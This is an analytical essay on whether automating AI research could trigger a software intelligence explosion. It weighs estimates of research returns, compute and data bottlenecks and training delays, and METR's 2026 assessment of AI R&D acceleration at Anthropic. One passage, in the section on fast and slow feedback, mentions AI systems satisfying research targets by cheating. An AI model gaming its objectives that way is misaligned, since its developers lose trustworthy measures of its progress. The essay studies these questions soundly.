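Counting papers or authors leaves out contributions from other fields. For example, transformers, the networks behind modern language models, use residual connections, a technique developed largely in computer vision research that a count of language papers would miss. The effect on r depends on whether the missing research grew faster or slower than the counted research. If efficiency doubles three times while the number of language papers doubles twice, r is 1.5. A full count might have doubled only one and a half times if the missing research grew more slowly, making r 2, or three times if it grew faster, making r 1.

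Ho and Whitfill tried to avoid the problem by using OpenAI's own figures for 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency across the industry improved about threefold a year. They weighted staff and compute by their estimated shares of research spending, with compute at two-thirds. By that measure, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which gives an r of about 0.96. This method ignores academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true figure may be higher.

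A larger problem is that compute and researchers increased together. Some of the gains attributed to researchers in these estimates may have needed the extra compute, and some algorithms, including the transformer, help much more at large scale than at small scale. If so, r would be lower on fixed hardware. To illustrate the size of the effect, Ho and Whitfill assume that labour makes up one-third of research input and compute two-thirds. Doubling the number of AI researchers on the same hardware then raises research input by only about 26%. The assumption divides every estimate of r by three, which leaves the central values between about 0.3 and 0.6. The reduction would be smaller if AI researchers found ways to learn more from each experiment.

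Most of the estimates cover only a model's initial training and leave out later improvements, such as fine-tuning it for particular tasks or giving it better scaffolding. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped in a particular field as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a roughly hundredfold increase. Anthropic once estimated informally that such improvements were worth a threefold increase in compute every year, about as much as better training algorithms. Eth and Davidson conclude that counting them might double r.

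### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden tried to combine these corrections in August 2025. They started from the estimate for computer vision and adjusted it step by step.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it | More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Add 45% | The data omit gains made after initial training | 4 |
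| Cut by a quarter | Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Cut by 44% | Researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Some of the easier ideas will be gone before full automation | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point because large upward and downward corrections nearly cancel, so it is sensitive to small changes in any one of them. The doubling in the second row, for example, is a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.6.

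Davidson and Houlden allow for this by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6, or from a third of their median to three times it. They treat equal proportional steps within the range as equally likely, which puts about 58% of the probability above 1. Their estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation therefore follows from the range they chose and is no more reliable than that range.

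Their headline forecast depends on r, the initial speed-up from automation (a median of eight times), the benefit of adding more researchers at once, and the distance to the limits of software. They ran many simulations with different values of all four to get their 60% chance of three years' progress in one year and 20% chance of ten years' progress. The chances of fitting the same progress into four months were about 40% and 10%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They estimate that the median scenario in *AI 2027* is about as fast as the fastest fifth of their own.

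At their median values, acceleration contributes little to this. Software had been doubling about every three months by their measure, so an eightfold speed-up shortens that to about eleven days. With r at 1.2, each doubling then takes about 97% as long as the last. Software would have to double twenty times before progress was twice as fast as at the start, and in their model r falls below 1 before that happens. The typical forecast is therefore a large, one-time increase in speed that lasts for a while, and only the simulations with a higher r look much like Good's explosion.

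### How far is software from its limits?

An r above 1 today would also matter less if software were near its efficiency limit. Davidson and Houlden put that limit at 10^6 to 10^16 times the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers. Reaching it would take 6 to 16 years at the recent pace, with effective compute growing about tenfold a year.

Davidson and Houlden begin by comparing how efficiently AI and people learn. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of human learning takes about 10^24 operations. They assume that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10^28, which makes human learning 10,000 times as efficient. They allow for this ratio to be anywhere from a hundred to a million.

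The rest of the estimate concerns how far software could surpass the brain. A language model trains most efficiently on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the numbers it learns. A brain has about 100 trillion connections but, at one piece of data a second, takes in only about a billion pieces in thirty years. Nobody knows whether the same rule applies to brains, but if it does, a model could match one with 10,000 to 100,000 times less training compute. Davidson and Houlden add smaller gains from better teaching material, from faster signals than nerves can carry, and from AI systems that share their internal states instead of talking. Multiplying their guesses gives a factor between 10^4 and 10^14, and they lower the top to 10^10 in case they have counted some gains twice.

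The comparison with human learning is the firmer half of this argument, because human brains show that such efficiency is possible. Past software progress gives little support to either half. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is about a hundredfold over three years, for GPT-2-level systems. They also assume that r declines steadily until the limit, though it might drop much sooner if further gains required enormous experiments.

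### How many researchers can work at once?

All of these estimates come from periods when the number of researchers grew at an ordinary pace. Full automation could quickly multiply that number by thousands. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that we could then no longer infer from r alone whether progress accelerates.

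Trammell imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds. Better tools would let more engineers work at once. An accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, would let them test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and assumes that the pace of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to use them together. If a company could run 20 million AI researchers but coordinate only 100,000, another 20 million would not speed up research.

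The outcome depends on how quickly coordination improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, an r above 1 produces an explosion, as usual. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion comes later. If it improves more slowly than the technology as a whole, automation might speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In all three cases, an r below 1 rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, so the historical estimates of r can still be evidence against an explosion even where they can't show that one would happen.

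AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and experimental results without years of training. Trammell expects a large, one-time gain from this. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than human ones. Each copy could also become a better scientist, which would speed up research without adding more copies.

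### An experiment that would narrow the range

More historical data of the same kind would probably not help much, because researchers, compute and the difficulty of the work all increased together. Trammell proposes giving AI agent teams of different sizes the same problem and the same amount of time, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train. The results would show at what team size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination changes that size. Repeating the trial from the improved program would show how much harder further gains are to find.

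The same experiment could also vary the compute. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group improves the software, which would directly test their threefold cut. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, since outsiders now have to guess. Even a well-run trial on a small model might mislead, because a method that works there can fail in the largest systems. Checking this would take enough compute to train one of those systems, which few organisations have.

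## Could compute, data or training time hold the acceleration back?

A company could copy an AI researcher as many times as its hardware allows, but all the copies would have to test their ideas on the same chips. They would also need data to train each new model and would have to wait while it trained. The condition that r exceeds 1 doesn't account for these limits on compute, data and training time.

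### A thousand times more researchers on the same chips

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough compute for 100 experiments a day. Automation then gives it the equivalent of a million researchers, but it can still run only 100 experiments a day. If careful thinking can replace experiments, the researchers will work out most answers in advance and use the 100 experiments for the rest. Economists would call researchers and compute substitutes in this case. If every serious idea needs an experiment, most of the researchers will be waiting for compute, and researchers and compute are complements.

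Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula that covers both cases and everything in between:

Research effort = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. Here σ measures how easily research labour can substitute for compute, whereas in Tadepalli's model it measured how easily one research task could substitute for another. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in researchers while compute stays fixed, with the two inputs weighted equally.

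| σ | Research effort, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2.6 | 330 |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers on fixed hardware can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. The ceiling is twice the original effort when σ is 0.5 and about 500 times when σ is 0.9. However high the ceiling, progress on fixed hardware could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find over time. In that case a fixed number of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, the usual condition on r applies. When σ is exactly 1, the condition applies to r multiplied by labour's share of research input, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three.

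To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute rather than pay. On the simplest reading, they were replacing researchers with compute because it had become relatively cheaper. This gives an estimate of 2.6 for σ, which would make a software intelligence explosion possible.

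Their other model counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. If a company's research compute grows tenfold while its main training runs also grow tenfold, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. By this measure, the cost of an experiment rose faster than pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests they could not do without them. This model's estimate of σ is −0.1. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

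The two models differ in one assumption, whether a useful experiment has to grow along with the largest training runs. The data can't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute in every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, and they admit this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The first model's estimate is also not very stable, falling to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when compute is priced another way. The second model's estimate stays near or below zero in every check.

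If the second model is right, automation would not bring even a large one-time speed-up, and Davidson and Houlden's median of eight times would be far too high. Chan and colleagues suggest that speed-ups could be substantial because progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, but that doesn't follow when researchers and compute are complements. With σ at 0.5, cutting the number of researchers to a tenth reduces research effort by 82%, while multiplying it by ten raises research effort by only 82%.

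### Did past progress depend on growing scale?

The history of algorithms gives some support to the pessimistic model. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by training small models with and without the best-known improvements. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they gave about an eightfold gain, less than the 22-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers could not test brought the total to only about 76-fold.

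Much of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, to transformers. In the experiments, transformers were about eight times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at reaching a stricter one. Extrapolating the trend puts their advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 training budgets and several hundredfold for 2023 budgets. The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, or 11.7 doublings, and more than ten of those doublings come from these two changes.

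Some of the apparent progress in inventing new algorithms therefore came from an old algorithm becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips. That part of the progress would stop if hardware stayed fixed. Algorithms that gain value with scale are also hard to recognise in small experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some might even do worse than existing methods until they are scaled up.

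This doesn't limit what software can do at a fixed scale. A leading company already trains very large models, so a successor to the transformer could give it a large gain on its existing hardware. But AI researchers would have to find that successor, and between 2012 and 2023 people found one architecture of that importance. The study's figures are also less certain than they look. Its largest models had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, and it leaves out the later stages of training that produced reasoning models.

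### Getting more out of each experiment

The obvious response to a shortage of compute is to test ideas on small models and predict how those ideas will perform at full size. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their second model. If runs a thousandth of the size reliably predict full-size results, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But a fixed advantage, however large, raises the limit compute places on progress only once. For progress to keep accelerating, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

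Predictions from small runs can also be wrong. The older rule for balancing model size against training data came from experiments that were too small and had other flaws. Developers who followed it made their models too large for the amount of data they used. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting the rule gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets, although nobody knows how many developers had followed it.

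Automated researchers could also waste fewer experiments, as Aschenbrenner expected. Better algorithms help less than it might seem. They let a company repeat last year's experiments with less compute, but they improve its full-size training runs just as much, and new experiments have to keep up with those runs.

Some ideas hardly need an experiment. If a researcher rewrites a program to do the same calculation faster, a quick test shows whether the output is unchanged and how much time the new version saves. Whitfill and Wu mention that DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Such savings are useful but limited, and an idea that changes what a model learns still has to be tested on a model.

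Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems fair. Researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, but nobody has shown how far they can extrapolate.

### Fast and slow feedback

Language models get most of their knowledge from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of such text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Experts can write examples for a model to imitate, but this gets harder once the model is better at the task than they are.

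For some subjects, developers have found another source of training data. The model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks the attempts, and training reinforces whatever worked. If a programming test takes a minute, a thousand machines can mark 10,000 attempts in ten minutes. The method also suits mathematics, because software can check formal proofs. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how quickly ability can rise under these conditions. According to Patel, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and by late 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

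A field trial of a new crop takes a season. Scientists can run many trials side by side, but ten rounds that each build on the last will take ten seasons, however clever the system that plans them. Much of the feedback in biology and medicine is similarly slow, and it is often noisy and expensive too.

AI research looks more like programming than farming, because researchers can measure the effects of a change to a training method fairly soon. Critics doubt that the right measurements exist. One of them, Cindy Wu, told Patel that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into targets that a system cannot satisfy by cheating. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good targets are available, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that learning methods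 tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also generates images well.

Patel also thinks AI can improve the data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the gain came from filtering text more carefully and generating synthetic text in better ways. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in other fields, so automated researchers could presumably do it too. The result is in tension with that of Gundlach and colleagues, who credit better datasets with roughly a threefold gain at most, though their study ends in 2023.

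Patel's reply is more convincing for AI research than for the rest of the world. A model that learns more from each crop trial will need fewer trials, but each one will still take a growing season. Patel says that current systems can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited compute might not make current systems good at work that nobody can score cleanly.

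Ord also warns that a score can rise sharply without meaning very much. Suppose a system makes a mistake every ten hours, then every thousand hours, and then never. The time between mistakes has gone to infinity, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

### Waiting for the next model to train

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose a company spends nine months on research for each new model and three months training it. If AI does the research a hundred times as fast, the research takes less than three days, but the training still takes three months, so new models arrive only about four times as often. The same thing happens in Burtsev's model of self-improvement.

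The company could train for a shorter time, but on the same chips one month of training uses only a third as much compute as three. If its algorithms became nine times as efficient, three months of training would be equivalent to using nine times the old compute, and one month to using three times. The company could also train a finished model further instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go. If neither goes far, research will accumulate between training runs and the steps between models will get larger, as Aschenbrenner suggested.

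Progress can be extremely fast even if generation time, Ord's term for the length of one round of improvement, has a minimum. Suppose ability starts at 1 and every three-month round adds the square of the current level. Over five rounds, or 15 months, ability rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If the same rule applied continuously, ability would reach infinity after three months.

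Progress could become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shortened fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month and so on, their total length grows without limit, however much each one achieves. Halving the length each time, as in Solomonoff's model, would be fast enough, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

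*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) calculates how a delay affects growth in the equation that Chan and colleagues use. If every improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI workforce and r is above 1, growth stays finite, but the total number of doublings is eventually multiplied by r each time that delay passes. With an r of 1.4 and a delay of three months, software that had doubled ten times would have doubled about 14 times after three months and about 20 times after six.

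Ord considers a milder course plausible, in which each round multiplies ability by the same factor. If that factor is two and AI gradually shortens the rounds from a year to three months, progress speeds up from doubling every year to growing sixteenfold every year. It then holds at that rate because the rounds can't get any shorter, and ability finally levels off as the software nears its limits. In this scenario, training time limits how fast progress can get, and the period of acceleration might be quite short.

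### Naam's case against a runaway

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam doubts that the loop is strong enough to accelerate at all. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates from current data that it would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects progress to be incredibly rapid compared with nearly any other technology.

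Naam's strongest argument is that keeping up the pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, including compute and money, because each improvement is harder to get than the one before. If he is right, AI's contribution may only keep progress steady as the work gets harder. AI would have to contribute even more in a software intelligence explosion, because with the hardware fixed, it would have to replace all the progress that new chips used to bring before it could speed anything up. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas see the same pattern in research spending. They find that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of it has cost more than the last.

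The size of the gap is open to dispute. Cunningham and colleagues, whose model Naam appears to be using, measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself only if each one-point gain makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop would then need to be about 1.7 times as strong, rather than five to ten times. Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation rough, and they think the productivity gain per point has been rising.

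Both estimates describe a period in which people still do much of the research, so they are weak evidence about what would happen after full automation. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration by September, but METR disputes this in a November report on Anthropic. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and then to fit many years of progress into one. He compares the gain to the entire advance from GPT-3 to GPT-6. But developers made that advance with rapidly growing compute, so his forecast depends on researchers being a good substitute for chips. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on whether they are.

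If better software alone is not enough to sustain the acceleration, AI could still design better chips and later help build more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats chip design and chip production as separate feedback loops with longer delays than the software loop, and argues that progress would very likely accelerate eventually if all three were running. In that case, a shortage of compute would delay an explosion, perhaps by years, because factories take time to build.

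Even if Naam is right that the loop will never sustain itself, progress could still be dangerously fast. Ord gives the example of a constant tenfold speed-up, which would bring a decade of progress every year with no further acceleration. The extra researchers would need to find enough worthwhile work to do with the chips they already had, but r would not have to be above 1 and training runs would not have to keep getting shorter.

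## What do measurements inside AI companies show so far?

By September 2026, Naam had seen no sign that AI progress was accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two months later, was based on eleven weeks of examining the company's internal data. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI had caused most of the change.

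Anthropic has reported an eightfold increase in the code each engineer produces, whereas METR's twofold figure is for growth in the models' abilities. Both could be right, because coding is only part of research, and research is only part of what makes models better.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on its study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen members of staff and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

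The interval describes the uncertainty within one method of analysing the scores. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other methods gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. It also suggests that other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a poorer guide to ability. Another possibility is that Anthropic accelerated more than its rivals did.

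The scores leave some doubt about whether this was purely a change of pace. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, its previous largest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. Unreleased models make that hard to maintain, and including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But the change may still be a mixture of the two. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), in which a forum user redrew METR's graph, found that the data also fit a jump with Mythos plus growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A one-off jump doesn't require a feedback loop, so on this reading there is less acceleration for the loop to explain.

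All of these figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader ability uncertain. In March, for example, METR reported in its *Notes*, a series of short research updates, that maintainers of open-source projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that had passed a popular coding test's automatic checks. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on more and more tests, which makes further gains harder to measure.

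Outsiders can't check the central conclusion and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a plausible reason.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR depends on companies' goodwill for future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. None of this is evidence that the estimate is wrong, and METR's open criticism of the redactions suggests it was not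 trying to please Anthropic.

Anthropic could benefit from either a high or a low result. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors may pay more for a company whose products improve ever faster. But Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress caused by AI, which gives the company a reason to prefer a figure just below two.

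In August, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research just under twice as fast. Publicly, it said the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version of the same report that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

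### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, mentions reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a time, regardless of how much research was done.

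Training compute is not the only compute that matters. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments too, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues. He uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and research compute stays on its old trend, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If research compute is double its old trend, researchers need to be only about 2.3 times as productive for the same speed-up. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the growth in research compute is counted.

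AI may deserve the credit for what extra compute contributed to Anthropic's recent progress, if the company would have bought that compute only because AI had made it worth having. This reasoning doesn't apply to a software intelligence explosion, where the extra compute would not be available.

This dispute also affects what the doubling implies about compute bottlenecks. Davidson argues that more research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without compute getting in the way. That would rule out the strongest bottleneck views, such as Whitfill and Wu's model in which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. But he assumes that only labour grew faster than before. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments, and if Tadepalli is right, the assumption is false. Davidson thinks a shortage of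 compute could still slow progress later.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI did double Anthropic's pace, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose models improve by 10 units a year, 5 from additional training compute and 5 from better software. If training compute still supplies 5, doubling the pace to 20 units requires 15 from software, three times as much as before.

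Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, because the pace rises only with the square root of labour. Cotra allows for a smaller software speed-up of two to three times, which would take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she thinks the required increase in labour may by now be about tenfold.

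Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own productivity gain at about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. If the true acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2, software must supply 9 units, or 1.8 times as much as before, and researchers need to be only about three times as productive.

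People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a repeat with about 40 developers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reported that the new data suggested more recent models do speed developers up, but that the method had become unreliable, partly because developers did not want to do some tasks without AI. The slowdown result is therefore out of date, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys.

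In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Read literally, this means that the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a gain of that size very unlikely. METR (2026) objected to several aspects of another Anthropic staff survey, including its sample size and the framing of its questions. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

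Counting code doesn't rely on self-assessment, but it is a poor measure of quality. Anthropic concedes that its figure, an eightfold increase in code, is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that, on standard economic assumptions, such an increase still implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

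Anthropic also gives each new model the task of making training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code* notes that nobody has audited these figures, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. Even if they are accurate, the models' abilities grew only about twice as fast as before over a similar period. An AI can become extremely good at one part of the work without speeding up the whole nearly as much.

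### Handing over more of the research

Research speeds up much more when AI can run whole projects than when it only writes the code for them. By Anthropic's count, the share of work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July. That share may have started from almost nothing. These figures measure how much the companies chose to hand over to AI, but not the value of the results.

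Favaro and Clark think people still choose problems better than Claude does. They also compared research decisions made by people and by Claude. The 2025 models made better decisions than people about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Choosing the next experiment is perhaps the part of this skill that matters most for the compute bottleneck, since a laboratory with a fixed number of chips gets more out of them by wasting fewer experiments.

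In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so a model could not score higher just by being better at programming. They recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as those attempts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

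If that trend continued, AI would reach a tenfold advantage about six months later. In 2024, Aschenbrenner assumed with little evidence that automated researchers could use compute ten times as well as people. TasteVal makes his assumption look more reasonable. But eight tasks are a small sample, and somebody had already chosen the problems, so the test doesn't measure the ability to decide what is worth studying.

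Recent models solve few complex debugging problems, though they generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, according to Cunningham and colleagues. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested to them that such contributions could come soon. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details of that analysis are redacted.

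### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, and the company attributed that to more compute and organisational investment.

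This is good evidence that a company can have AI write most of its code without its models improving any faster. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because Anthropic may have handed over more of the research, and the two companies' indexes may not measure the same abilities. It fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together, since steady progress at one leading company would mean the industry as a whole had sped up less than Anthropic had.

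Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, then gave a different account. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The effect may have appeared only after the company had collected the data for its October report, or he may have meant something that had been going on for longer at a steady pace. His remark deserves less weight than a measured trend because he made it in an interview and has models to promote.

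Public records of discoveries could be used to check all the companies' internal indexes. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. These records leave out discoveries that companies keep private, and mathematics could speed up without AI research doing so.

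### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled, the acceleration might not be self-sustaining. To be self-sustaining, it would have to continue without growth in staff, hardware or other outside inputs, and Anthropic was still adding to these. In September, Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop was still too weak, at about 9% per index point against a threshold of 15%. Their finding depends on a product of three quantities.

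strength of the loop = r × s × 6.5

- r is the returns to research effort. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year.
- s is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- 6.5 is the number of points the index gains when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7, the base of natural logarithms. A doubling adds about 4.5 points. This figure comes from past increases in training compute, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect.

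The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. If r is 1, s has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which is the 15% threshold. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it from Opus 4.7 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate s, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when nobody had conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's researchers have since reported the fourfold gain. If their productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, s is ln(4)/16, or about 0.09. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, so each improvement would lead to a smaller one.

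The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only people's productivity, and people are only one input to research, so the true value of s over this period may well have been below 9%. But 9% is an average since early 2025, so if the gain per point has been rising, the recent value is higher.

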